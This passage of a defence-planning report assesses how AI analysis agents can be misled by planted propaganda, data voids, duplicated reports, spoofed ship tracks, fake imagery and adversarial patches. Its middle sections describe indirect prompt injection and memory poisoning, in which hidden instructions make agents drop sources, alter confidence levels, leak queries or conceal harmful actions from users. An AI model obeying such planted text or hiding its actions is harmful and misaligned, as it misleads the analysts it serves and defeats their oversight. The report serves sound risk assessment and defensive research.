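Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target such gaps, but they doubt that the Pravda network does, because it copies pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not other media have covered the subject. This is a fair argument about the network's purpose, but planners can't use it to judge what a more selective attacker could achieve. Bulk copying may also fill some gaps by accident.

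Counting links to Pravda sites can also understate the effect. Sadeghi writes that in a NewsGuard test in May 2025, some chatbots had stopped citing the network but repeated the same stories from other Russian propaganda sites. ISD found only two Pravda links in its 300 answers, which may mean that the network had little influence or that its claims reached the chatbots in another way. Blocking the network's sites would leave the original articles available.

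There are reasons to be cautious about both sides' claims. NewsGuard sells AI companies data on false claims, so it benefits from alarm, although that doesn't make its findings wrong. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, has claimed that his websites "infected approximately 35 per cent of all worldwide artificial intelligence", as UTS notes. That is close to NewsGuard's headline figure, but he has reason to boast. Alyukov and colleagues call their study preliminary, and they did not test hallucination as an alternative explanation. They think it unlikely because several chatbots made the same errors and none invented a web address.

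### What later audits found

NewsGuard has repeated its audits with other false claims from the news, not all of them Russian. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the share of answers repeating false claims rose from 18 per cent in August 2024 to 35 per cent in August 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points to two changes developers made in between. Chatbots refused fewer questions and gained access to the web. These changes made the chatbots more useful for some questions but also gave false claims more chances to appear in their answers.

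The rise is less certain than the headline makes it seem. Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, put the rate at 28 per cent in June 2025, and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put it at 20 per cent a month later. A comparison of July with the previous August would have shown a rise of 2 percentage points, not 17. Chatbots do not change that much in a month, but the claims used to test them do. The June audit covered 330 answers about only ten or so claims, and many chatbots get the same claim wrong when it is hard to check, so the result depends heavily on which claims the auditors choose. The most repeated claim in June was that a Chinese military plane had flown into Iran, which is the kind of claim an intelligence analyst might ask about.

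The rate was still above 28 per cent in January 2026, when NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) covered 11 chatbots and ten claims. But in August 2026 two NewsGuard researchers helped the American broadcaster NPR write 30 questions based on Chinese, Iranian and Russian falsehoods that had first appeared since December 2025. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reported that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", but that more caution was needed with the AI summaries at the top of some search engines' results. Products built on similar models can evidently differ in how well they handle what they retrieve, so a planner can't assume a government tool is as safe as the best chatbot.

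Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six commercial chatbots on emerging news. Their accuracy varied substantially between regions, and they became much less reliable when the question itself was flawed. In NewsGuard's tests in January 2025, chatbots did worse in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in other languages, and other testers found them especially prone to citing Pravda articles in Gaelic and the Nordic languages, according to Sadeghi. But ISD found little difference between the five languages it tested, all of which have plenty of reliable news. An average rate over English questions about famous events would be a poor guide to how well a system works for following a small country's local press.

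### When true information is missing

A government can create a data void by restricting information, without publishing anything false. In Breaking Defense's *The AI disinformation gap the Pentagon may be missing*, the analyst Mark Ginsberg gives several examples from the Middle East. Iran shut down its internet in January 2026 during domestic unrest. Israel restricts reporters' access to Gaza, and Gulf states tightly control reporting on Iranian missile strikes. The US government has pressed satellite companies to limit the images they publish, and several have complied.

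Ginsberg is mainly concerned with what future models will learn, but the effect appears sooner in retrieval. A system that always reads five pages will fill the five places with whatever pages are left. Suppose that 40 pages discuss protests in an Iranian city, 36 by residents and reporters and four by state media. If authorship makes no difference to the ranking, state media will fill an average of 0.5 of the five places. If a shutdown leaves only one of the 36 pages, state media will fill four of the five without publishing anything new.

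Missing images cause a different error. If the last published picture of an air base predates a missile strike, the system may describe the base as intact and cite a genuine photograph. An analyst who opens the source will find support for the answer. The photograph's date is the only sign of the error, and it helps only if someone knows that newer images should exist.

The governments in these examples mostly had other aims, so they are poor examples of deliberate attacks on sources. Iran wanted to silence protesters, according to Ginsberg, and governments at war commonly hide damage from the enemy. Their controls still limit what a system can retrieve, whatever the motive. Controls by allies may be harder to notice, because analysts are less likely to suspect a friendly government of distorting information. An agency with its own satellites can fill some of the gaps, but a foreign ministry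 that relies on open sources may not know the gaps exist. Ginsberg's piece is an opinion article and does not measure these effects, so their size is unknown.

An absence of reports is also easy to misread as evidence that nothing happened. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of a large protest today, and in normal times nine out of ten such protests produce at least one report online. If no reports appear, the chance that a protest took place falls to about 9 per cent. If an internet shutdown means that only one protest in twenty produces a report, the chance falls only to about 49 per cent. A system that finds no reports should therefore reach very different conclusions in the two cases, but it can only do so if it knows about the shutdown.

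### Three reports or one

The opposite mistake is to treat many reports as strong evidence when they all come from one source. Suppose a planner thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that a ship is carrying weapons parts, and then finds three websites reporting that it is. Each report is four times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false, which is a likelihood ratio of 4.

The calculation is easiest using odds. A probability of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19, and each independent report multiplies the first number by 4.

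| What the three reports are | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate observations | 1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 19 | 77% |
| One observation and two copies | 1 × 4 = 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Claims that an adversary would publish whether or not they were true | 1 × 1 = 1 to 19 | 5% |

The same three pages can justify a search at sea or no action at all, depending on where they came from. Counting copies as separate observations also makes the error grow quickly. Ten copies of one report would put the probability above 99.99 per cent, when it should still be 17 per cent.

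The likelihood ratio of 1 in the last row depends on the adversary's habits, not on how convincing the report looks. If a source publishes every damaging story about a rival, true or false, the fact that it published a story is no evidence that the story is true. If it prefers false stories, publication should lower the probability that the story is true. To estimate the ratio, an analyst has to know who is publishing and why, and the page's text may not reveal either.

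Tests suggest that models handle false material found by search badly, although the evidence is still thin. Bi and colleagues asked ten agents 120 shopping questions and presented the same false claim about an invented brand in three ways, using the same number of planted pages each time. The claim appeared as a bare assertion, then inside a plausible guide or review, and finally with apparent corroboration such as ratings, certificates and user feedback. Another model scored the agents from 0 to 2 on how well they recognised evidence that was unverifiable or only appeared independent. The average score fell from 1.02 for the bare assertion to 0.33 for the corroborated version.

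A warning to be careful about sources helped but did not solve the problem. With the warning, agents fetched new evidence from an untainted source in about 17 per cent of runs, up from about 2 per cent. They did so equally often for all three versions of the claim, but still endorsed the fake brand in 28.6 per cent of runs with the bare assertion and 38.6 per cent with the corroborated one. The checks therefore seem to have prevented fewer errors when the claim was corroborated. Agents accepted the claim and then checked it in only a handful of runs, too few to establish why.

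Agents also differed widely. Without a warning, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed the fake brand in 29.7 per cent of runs with the bare assertion and 51.6 per cent with apparent corroboration. With a warning and apparent corroboration, Kimi K3 endorsed it in 18.8 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 42.9 per cent. The researchers could switch step-by-step reasoning on and off in two models, and having it on lowered the rate by 9 to 20 percentage points.

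The experiment doesn't isolate repetition, because certificates and ratings make a page look more official as well as better supported. Other results also give some support to Jan and Perdue's claim that AI systems treat repetition as proof. In PoisonedRAG, five passages written for the same purpose counted as five separate sources, and the attack weakened as more clean passages appeared alongside them. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, about a third of the answers that cited Pravda without supporting its claims presented the network as one side of "conflicting reports", as if it had made its own observations. But nobody has shown how a model's confidence differs between three copies of one report and three separate observations of a military event.

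## Assessing the risk from hidden instructions, stored memory and other agents

The planted pages described so far mislead a system through the claims they contain. Indirect prompt injection instead hides instructions in a document, and an agent that follows them is no longer working for its user. The attack is indirect because the attacker never types anything into the system and relies on the system to fetch or open the document.

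### Why a model may obey what it reads

Most software keeps commands and data apart. When a clerk types a name into a well-built database form, the database treats it as data and won't run it as a command, whatever it contains. A language model instead receives the operator's standing instructions, the analyst's question and the fetched documents as a single sequence of tokens. Developers put markers around each part and train the model to give the operator and the user priority over documents. But because the model learns this priority from examples, it usually follows it but can fail to.

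A filter shouldn't delete every instruction, because genuine documents often contain them. The writer of an embassy cable may tell readers to disregard last week's figures, and a good summary should take that into account. Whether the system should act on such an instruction depends on who wrote it and why, which may not be clear from the text alone.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. They argued that connecting a model to retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so that reading an untrusted page becomes like running an untrusted program. They demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, and on applications they had built. Text on a web page that human visitors couldn't see still affected the chatbot reading it. A manipulated chatbot could hide sources, misreport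 search results and look for further evidence to support the attacker's claim. These demonstrations show what was possible in 2023 but not how often such attacks would succeed.

### How often injections succeed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and then gave the user a final answer with no hint of it. About 3 per cent of attempts (8,648) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

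Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is within a single turn. Contestants could read the conversation up to the point where their text entered it, and they knew exactly which action to trigger. A foreign intelligence service would seldom know as much about an analyst's agent. But the success rates also include contestants' failed drafts, which lower them. An attacker can rent the same commercial model, practise on it and use only the version that works best, so a well-prepared attempt could have a much higher chance of success than 3 per cent.

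Developers also publish results from their own tests. The table gives Anthropic's results for its Claude models, taken from Anthropic and from reports by VentureBeat and The Decoder (*Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*).

| Model | Test | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% after 1 attempt, 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
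| Opus 4.5 | Browser, attacker who adapts | 8.0% of attacks, or 1.4% with added safeguards | Anthropic |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacker who adapts | 7.03% of single attempts, or 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | General Gray Swan test | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | General Gray Swan test | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

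Attack success rates from different tests are not comparable, because the attacks and the number of attempts differ. A planner also learns very little from a supplier's single figure for a model, because the rate depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that, before safeguards were applied, attackers hijacked Opus 4.8 in a browser about 31 per cent of the time, far more often than in coding.

The first row also shows that extra attempts help an attacker less than they would if each had the same independent chance of success. If that chance were 4.7 per cent for every attempt on Opus 4.5, at least one of ten attempts would succeed 38 per cent of the time, and at least one of a hundred more than 99 per cent of the time. The measured figure for a hundred is 63 per cent. Some targets apparently fail after a few attempts while others resist almost all of them, and a planner can't tell from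 an average which kind the naval agent is.

The result for Opus 5 is an improvement, but zero successes in 129 scenarios are still compatible with a true success rate for attacks of about 2 per cent. Anthropic tested the model in its own software, and an agency that runs it in different software may not get the same protection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December that developers may never fully solve prompt injection. Attackers are also still improving, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds of the Gray Swan competition up to August 2026.

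### What a hijacked agent could do to an intelligence report

Suppose the naval agent is researching a cargo ship and opens a page on which the ship's owner has hidden instructions. The least conspicuous result would be that the agent leaves out a source. In one scenario used by Dziemian and colleagues, a user asks for urgent emails, and a fake marketing email instructs the agent to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and keep it out of the summary. In a successful attack, the agent did so and presented a normal-looking summary. Similarly, an intelligence report could omit the one port record that contradicts its conclusion. Reviewers would probably miss the omission, because they check the sources that a report cites.

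The agent could also change how certain the report sounds. Intelligence assessments usually state a level of confidence, and a commander may order a boarding on "high" confidence but ask for more evidence on "moderate". If the agent changed only that word, an analyst who checked every cited fact against its source would find no errors.

A third danger is disclosure. An agent that browses the web sends a request to each site it visits, and the site's owner can see the request. A hijacked agent could include part of the analyst's question in that request. Greshake and colleagues listed leaked chat sessions among the possible harms. For an intelligence agency, the question may be more sensitive than the answer. A shipping company that learned a navy was asking about one of its vessels could move the cargo to another ship.

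Published success rates are a poor guide to the first two harms. In 39 of the 41 competition scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken a particular action, such as marking an email as read. The other two were judged only on what the agent wrote. An injection that only changes the wording of a report might succeed more often, because the agent doesn't have to do anything it was trained to recognize as unsafe. However, none of these tests measured how often an injection changes a confidence level.

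### Stored memory

If an agent has no memory, an injection affects only the session in which the agent reads it. An agent with memory may save a note from the malicious document and act on it weeks later, when the document is no longer in its context. This attack works only if the agent stores the note, the agent retrieves it during a later task, and the note affects the result.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether instructions hidden in news articles, legal filings and other documents could make AI assistants store a false note about the user. GPT-5.5 stored up to 99.8 per cent of the notes about the user's preferences and beliefs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored up to 64.2 per cent. Claude stored only 6.5 per cent of the notes meant to change how the assistant used its tools. The high rates depended on wording refined by an automated search. With a cruder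 attack, GPT-5.5 stored just 4.2 per cent of the notes about preferences and beliefs.

The researchers then started new conversations without the document. When the new task was related to the note, the whole attack succeeded in 41 to 74 per cent of tests of what the assistant said and 3 to 66 per cent of tests of what it did, depending on the model. When the task was unrelated, the rates were at most 1 and 5 per cent respectively. One bad document is therefore unlikely to corrupt everything an assistant does later. The risk is greater for an analyst who works on one country for years, because most of their tasks will be related.

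These results also hold outside the laboratory. Pulipaka and colleagues tried 25 previously successful attacks on the public web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 worked on each. Because they chose attacks that had already worked, the 96 per cent rate is not an estimate of how often a new attack would work.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked the effects of a single injection across long sequences of office tasks. The study ran GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems and placed the injection in only one result, which the agent read during its first task. When all the tasks came from one field, such as banking, refined injections changed the agent's behaviour in at least one later task in 30 to 71 per cent of sequences, depending on the memory system.

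The agent also copied the injection by retrieving the bad note, acting on it and saving a new note about what it had done. In the A-MEM memory system, 63 per cent of the later tasks that retrieved the injection retrieved at least one entry written or altered after the original. An administrator who deletes the original note may therefore leave later entries that still contain the injection.

When Yang and colleagues mixed tasks from four fields, the injection still affected tasks outside its own field in four of the five memory systems, though less often. They then repeated the mixed tasks after filling the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, which is closer to how an agency would use an agent. The injection affected between 0 and 5.3 per cent of later tasks, because the agent could retrieve many other notes instead of the bad one. At the 5.3 per cent rate, 45 per cent of the task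 sequences still included at least one affected task.

No memory system was safest in every test. Letta had the highest share of affected tasks in the single-field test, 46 per cent, but no affected tasks when it started with a full memory. A planner therefore can't choose a system from one published ranking and would have to test it with a realistic amount of stored material. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) found that agents designed to save and retrieve more are easier to exploit. Busy staff are likely to find those same agents the most useful.

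### Errors passed between agents

When an agency divides work among a chain of AI agents, each hand-over can drop the record of where a claim came from.

Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested how claims change along such a chain. They took claims that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts and passed each through five agents. Every agent had to write a "concise verified summary" for the next, although none had anything to verify the claim with. When all five agents used the same model, 62.7 per cent of the claims still had their original meaning at the end. In a chain of five different models, only 31.3 per cent did, and about 21 per cent had come to contradict the original. More than half of the loss of meaning in that chain occurred at the fourth agent, so a single weak model may cause most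 of the loss.

Cao and Dou then gave each agent a structured record with the claim's source, evidence, history and whether anything supported it. About 96 per cent of the claims now kept their meaning in both kinds of chain. Part of the improvement may come from the format, because the record had a separate field for the claim, which an agent could copy. The method preserves false claims as faithfully as true ones, but it lets the last agent, or a human reader, see that a claim has no support. This can fail if an agent drops part of the record, and the fourth agent in the mixed chain passed on the complete record only 64.6 per cent of the time. All the models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might distort claims less.

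*False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested deliberate deception, which the previous experiment did not include. One agent promoted an invented claim to five honest agents over ten rounds, by sending messages and by publishing articles on a simulated web that all of them could search. The researchers used 540 claims and ten models. The models accepted a claim at most 9.1 per cent of the time when asked about it with no other information. After the ten rounds, between 33.7 and 96.0 per cent of the honest agents accepted it, depending on the model and on which agents could message one another. The average was 35 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 50 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 94.5 per cent for the open model Qwen3-32B.

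When Yu and colleagues removed the lying agent halfway through tests of two small models, acceptance of its claims changed by less than one percentage point over the next five rounds, because the articles and the agents' memories remained. In one of the models, adding refutations to the simulated web reduced acceptance from 84 to 57 per cent, and sending a correction directly to every agent reduced it to 28 per cent.

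The experiment made deception easier by using claims about invented people, products and places, which no page on the simulated web could contradict. Its results are therefore evidence about data voids like the one around the invented Danish pilot. Agents discussing a well-documented subject would have more information to check a false claim against.

### Did agents on Moltbook treat repetition as proof?

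In their article for CEPA, Jan and Perdue base their claim about repetition on an online forum that they call OpenClaw. They describe it as a controlled environment that researchers created, where agents called Moltbots talked while humans could only watch. They write that when a claim appeared often enough there, "repetition itself became proof."

The forum was Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, not OpenClaw, which is software for running AI agents. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes Moltbook's members as agents that also work elsewhere as personal assistants and coding tools. The forum was not controlled either, since *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) reports that it was oriented towards agents but did not restrict human participation.

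People prompted much of what appeared on the Moltbook forum. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that about 17,000 human accounts operated the forum's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a security flaw let anyone post as any agent. Li used the timing of posts to estimate how many agents acted on their own. OpenClaw agents wake on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, so evenly spaced posts suggest an agent following its schedule and irregular ones suggest that a person intervened. Of the 9,838 agent accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent looked autonomous, 54.8 per cent looked human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

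Posting rhythm is only indirect evidence, since an unreliable server can also make an agent post irregularly. Li's figures also count accounts rather than posts, so they don't show how much of the content people prompted. Four accounts produced 32 per cent of all comments. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the first few days, could not verify that all the content came from autonomous agents.

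Research on how the agents influenced one another also counts against CEPA's claim. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared the meaning of posts over time and found that agents barely adapted to those they interacted with and reached no stable consensus. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical patterns seen in human communities, but these don't show that agents came to believe what they read. Neither study tested whether agents accepted false claims, and Li and colleagues assumed that no people took part.

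Li cites earlier work in which about a third of the messages on Moltbook duplicated popular templates. Nobody has shown that this repetition convinced any agent, so Moltbook does not support the claim.

The experiment by Yu and colleagues is better evidence, but it supports only part of what Jan and Perdue say. Agents did accept false claims from one another, but acceptance rose only from 84.4 to 88.5 per cent when the researchers raised the number of liars from one to five. A single liar was enough to produce most of the effect, although it too repeated itself in every round. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists repetition as one cause of spreading errors, along with agents taking each other's output as a premise and storing unverified claims for later use. The experiments described here give more support to the other two causes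 than to repetition.

Li cites an analysis that found prompt injections in 2.6 per cent of the content on Moltbook within days of the forum's opening. An agency that lets its AI agents read what outside agents write should expect some of that text to contain injected instructions.

### What isolation from the internet changes

No published test covers a classified network, so the effects of isolation have to be inferred from how the attacks work. On an isolated network, an attacker can't publish a page and wait for the agent to fetch it, and a hijacked agent can't send the analyst's question to an outside website. Greshake and colleagues described injections in which a short text makes the model download longer instructions, and these would fail too. The attacker also gets no feedback from the target, so the success rate of a single well-prepared attempt is a better guide to the risk than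 the rate after a hundred attempts.

A classified network may still import outside material such as press reports, papers from allied governments, commercial data and the contents of captured phones and laptops. Greshake and colleagues noted that an attacker can reach even an offline model by poisoning the files it retrieves. An adversary who expects to lose a laptop could plant a malicious file on it for whoever searches it. An officer who reads the file before approving its transfer won't see invisible text, and virus scanners look for harmful code, not for injections written in ordinary language.

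Isolating a network gives little protection once a file with hidden instructions is inside it. An agent can omit a source or change a confidence level without an internet connection, and bad notes can still spread through memory and between agents. Restricting the agent's permissions can stop it from deleting files or sending messages, but it still needs permission to write the report, which the hidden instructions can distort.

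Isolated networks may also run older models if each new version needs separate approval. On the general Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 nearly three times as often as against Opus 5, so running one version behind could increase the risk. The planner should give imported documents their own row in the source inventory and list everyone who wrote or handled them outside the network as able to write to the agent's input.

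## Assessing the risk from false sensor data, imagery and tracking signals

Every attack described so far relies on text that a model reads. Military systems also take in ship positions, aircraft tracks, satellite images, video and intercepted speech. A false sensor reading can do as much harm as a false report, and analysts may trust it more because it seems to come from a machine rather than a person with an opinion.

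### How ships and aircraft report their own positions

Most large ships on international voyages must carry a transmitter for the automatic identification system (AIS), which helps them avoid collisions. It broadcasts the ship's identity number, position, course and speed by radio. Satellites and shore antennas with a range of about 60 miles pick up the broadcasts, and companies sell the combined data as a picture of world shipping. Aircraft broadcast their positions through a similar system called ADS-B. Transmitters in both systems normally get their position from satellite navigation such as GPS, and neither system requires proof that the position is true.

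A ship's track can be false for several reasons. The table is based partly on comments to Euronews (2021) by Bjorn Bergman, a data analyst at the monitoring group Global Fishing Watch.

| Cause | What happens | What may give it away |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty transmitter | The ship sends offset or reversed coordinates | Its track crosses the Himalayas or Antarctica |
| Dishonest crew | The ship sends an invented but plausible track | A satellite image shows no ship there |
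| Interference with satellite navigation | The ship's receiver works out the wrong position, and the crew broadcasts it in good faith | Many ships in the area go wrong together |
| Track added to the data | Someone inserts a track, and the ship itself sends nothing | Only shore antennas report it, some of them much too far away |

In the Black Sea in February 2023, Global Fishing Watch found four tankers broadcasting elaborate false tracks hundreds of miles from their real positions. The best-documented cases involve ships, but ADS-B, the tracking system used by aircraft, is also vulnerable to false broadcasts.

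### The false warships of 2020 and 2021

Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, published in July 2021, begins with sailing boats that appeared far out in the Atlantic although shore antennas had supposedly picked them up. The boats came from a website that ran simulated races. Someone had fed their made-up positions into a public AIS site, which passed the data on to other providers and paid services.

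Bergman then examined tracking data that seemed to show nine Swedish navy ships on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February 2021. The navy confirmed that the positions were false. In the technical details of the false messages, he found a pattern that genuine broadcasts lacked. He searched a global database for the pattern and found it in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels between August 2020 and July 2021.

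He compared the tracks of 15 of these ships, from seven countries, with radar and optical satellite images taken at the same time. None was where its suspect track put it. When the same ships' broadcasts looked normal, each one appeared in the image. One set of false tracks put the aircraft carrier HMS Queen Elizabeth and five other warships about 20 miles off Ireland, but the satellite image showed none of them there.

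Bergman could not check many of the other tracks, because no satellite had passed over at the right time. The radar satellites he used covered any place in Europe about every other day, so they would often miss a false track lasting a few hours. His search also depended on a pattern the forger had left by mistake. A forger who reads about the pattern can remove it, but still can't put a ship into someone else's satellite image.

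The most dangerous of these tracks was for the British destroyer HMS Defender. On 18 and 19 June 2021 the ship was docked in Odesa, in view of a live webcam, while AIS showed it sailing to the Russian naval base at Sevastopol. A few days later it did sail through disputed waters off Crimea, and Russian forces claimed to have fired warning shots. A false track during that voyage could have made it look like an attack. Bergman did not establish who made the tracks or how the tracks got into the AIS data.

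### Interference in the Gulf and the Baltic

Jamming drowns out the signals from navigation satellites, while spoofing replaces them with fake ones. Either can corrupt the reported positions of hundreds of ships at once without anyone tampering with AIS itself.

Since the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026, most of the evidence has come from the Gulf. Within days, at least 1,000 civilian ships there had navigation problems, according to data the tracking firm Starboard Maritime Intelligence shared with The Insider (*At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf are experiencing navigation problems*). Schuler's *Electronic Fog of War* (2026) reports more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation in the 24 hours to 10 March. That day, ships off the United Arab Emirates seemed to sail in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. A system that used only their positions would have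 reported a convoy, but the tracking platform MarineTraffic replayed the data and found that the tracks did not match the headings the ships had reported.

The Insider notes that several coastal states, possibly including the Emirates and Qatar, may have been trying to misdirect satellite-guided weapons, so the interference may not have been meant to mislead analysts. But an adversary could hide a deliberate false track among the accidental ones.

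Later figures need more care. In November 2026, an expert witness told a UK parliamentary hearing that jamming had affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz that June, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills* (2026). But UKMTO, the British office that monitors merchant shipping in the region, charted no more than about 70 ships a day crossing the strait that summer in its *Voluntary Reporting Area Overview* (2026). The witness may have included ships anchored nearby, or the figure may be from June 2025, when Israel and Iran fought a 12-day war.

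He also mentioned the Baltic but gave no number for it. The National reports, without naming a source, that 98 per cent of all recorded GPS jamming happens in the Gulf. If so, the Baltic accounts for very little, but that figure also depends on where people record jamming.

UKMTO's own counts, based on AIS alone, have different gaps. UKMTO listed five ships that crossed in one week of August under false flags, such as those of Mali and Nicaragua. Their reported positions may have been correct, but a system that used the flag to look up a ship's owner would have relied on false information.

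### Fake satellite images and video

Early in the US-Iran war, the Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted satellite images that it said showed a US radar "completely destroyed" at a base in Qatar. Chopra (2026) reports for the news agency AFP, in *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, that researchers found someone had used AI to make the fake from a 2025 Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain. A row of cars stood in identical positions in the original and the fake.

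The claim behind the fake was partly true. Genuine images from the satellite company Planet Labs showed damage to the US radar, according to a Financial Times analysis summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI-modified satellite images spark new wave of misinformation online*. An analyst who dismissed the damage because the picture was fake would also have been wrong.

Fake video and photographs were more common. The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral* reports that The New York Times counted more than 110 different AI-generated fakes in the first two weeks. After Iran claimed to have hit the aircraft carrier USS Abraham Lincoln, some fakes showed it on fire, though the US said the ship was undamaged. Genuine footage can mislead too. In October Full Fact's *Compilation video shared of ‘US strikes on Iran’* (2026) found that a video mixed fakes with real clips from Lebanon and Gaza.

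Reputable publishers can also distribute false images. Der Spiegel withdrew several war photographs that were very likely AI-generated, and The Decoder traces them through a French agency to a supplier called SalamPix. Several other German outlets were affected, but they could not corroborate one another because they shared a supplier. On 31 August, *Trump Shares AI Video* (Walker, 2026) reported that the US president had shared an AI-made video that appeared to show an American attack on Iran's Kharg Island. It wasn't clear whether he believed it. An AI agent told to trust official accounts might have recorded the attack as real, although it never happened.

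Fakes also make it easier to deny real events. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) argues that every side can use generative AI to replace documented facts with permanent doubt. An attacker who wants to delay a decision may therefore gain as much by calling a real image fake as by making a fake one. The limits on published satellite images also left analysts with fewer genuine images to compare.

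Software that detects fakes gives limited help. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, trained five detectors on real and synthetic overhead images at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The best correctly classified 99 per cent of images from familiar sources. When the real images and the image generators were both unfamiliar, the five detectors' accuracy ranged from 69 to 82 per cent. The top scorer caught 72 per cent of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7 per cent of the genuine images.

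When few images are fake, most of that detector's warnings would be false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 images are fake, it flags 72 of the fakes and about 690 genuine images, so fewer than one warning in ten is correct. Small changes to individual pixels may be even harder to catch. Zaveri and Maiya (2026, *Towards a Better Characterization of Adversarial Attacks in Geospatial Imagery*) tested 20 models and found that the models most often confused images altered this way with authentic ones.

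In the war itself, people exposed fakes by simpler means. A widely shared image seemed to show that jets had bombed an aircraft painted on the ground in Iran. Its coordinates were gibberish, and AFP found the invisible watermark that Google's AI tools add. An attacker who uses a tool without a watermark and checks the coordinates will leave neither clue.

### Decoys and patterns that mislead image recognition

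The picture of the bombed decoy painting was fake, but militaries have long used real decoys. A dummy aircraft can make a human or machine observer report an aircraft that isn't there, and camouflage can make them miss a real one. An *adversarial patch* is a newer form of camouflage, a printed pattern computed to confuse an image-recognition model.

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, tested adversarial patches, which are patterns designed to make image-recognition models fail, for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of three recognition models, fixed them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. In a digital test, the attacks cut detection to almost nothing. The printed patches worked at about 100 feet but not much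 higher, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. A patch might have to be the size of a football field to work at realistic distances.

The researchers calculated that even a patch that worked in 99 per cent of video frames would reveal the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough to track it. The calculation assumes that failures are spread evenly. If the patch failed only from certain angles, the vehicle could stay hidden for longer.

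They also simulated metal reflectors on vehicles in radar images. These cut a model's detection score from 57 to 32 per cent, but retraining brought it back to 56. Speech was easier to disguise. Simply lowering the recordings' sampling rate cut the share of speakers a program identified from 82 to 32 per cent, while a sophisticated attack designed for AI cut it only to 70 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues at RAND concluded that attacks meant to hide objects threaten US forces less than academic papers imply. They left the study of decoys to later research, so their conclusion doesn't cover an adversary who wants to show a commander a fake build-up. They did note that many false detections would tie up the staff who have to check them.

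Newer work makes patches look somewhat more practical at short range. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, put printed sheets about 1.2 metres long on car roofs. From a height of about 40 metres, the detector's confidence fell to between 20 and 34 per cent of normal. From 60 metres the results varied more, with confidence at 21 per cent of normal in one test in shade and 75 per cent in another in sunlight. The attackers again knew everything about the detector, an old one called YOLOv3.

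Much of the effect may come from simply covering the vehicle's roof. In a digital test, a random pattern reduced the detection score from 56 to 20 per cent, and the best-performing roof pattern reduced it to 4 per cent. This supports RAND's view that ordinary camouflage is often good enough. Researchers have also targeted models that describe satellite images in words. *GeoThreat* (2026) presents attacks meant to make such models give a wrong answer of the attacker's choosing, which would be more useful to a deceiver than making a detector miss a vehicle.

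### Every side watches the same feeds

Chinese firms have built businesses on tracking US forces from commercial data. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Jing'an Technology claimed to have located more than 100 US warships and recorded over 100,000 military movements in a few days around the start of February 2026 by comparing ship and flight data. MizarVision published counts of the aircraft gathering at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Both firms have reason to exaggerate. Jing'an also released what it called a recording of communications between two US stealth bombers, then deleted it.

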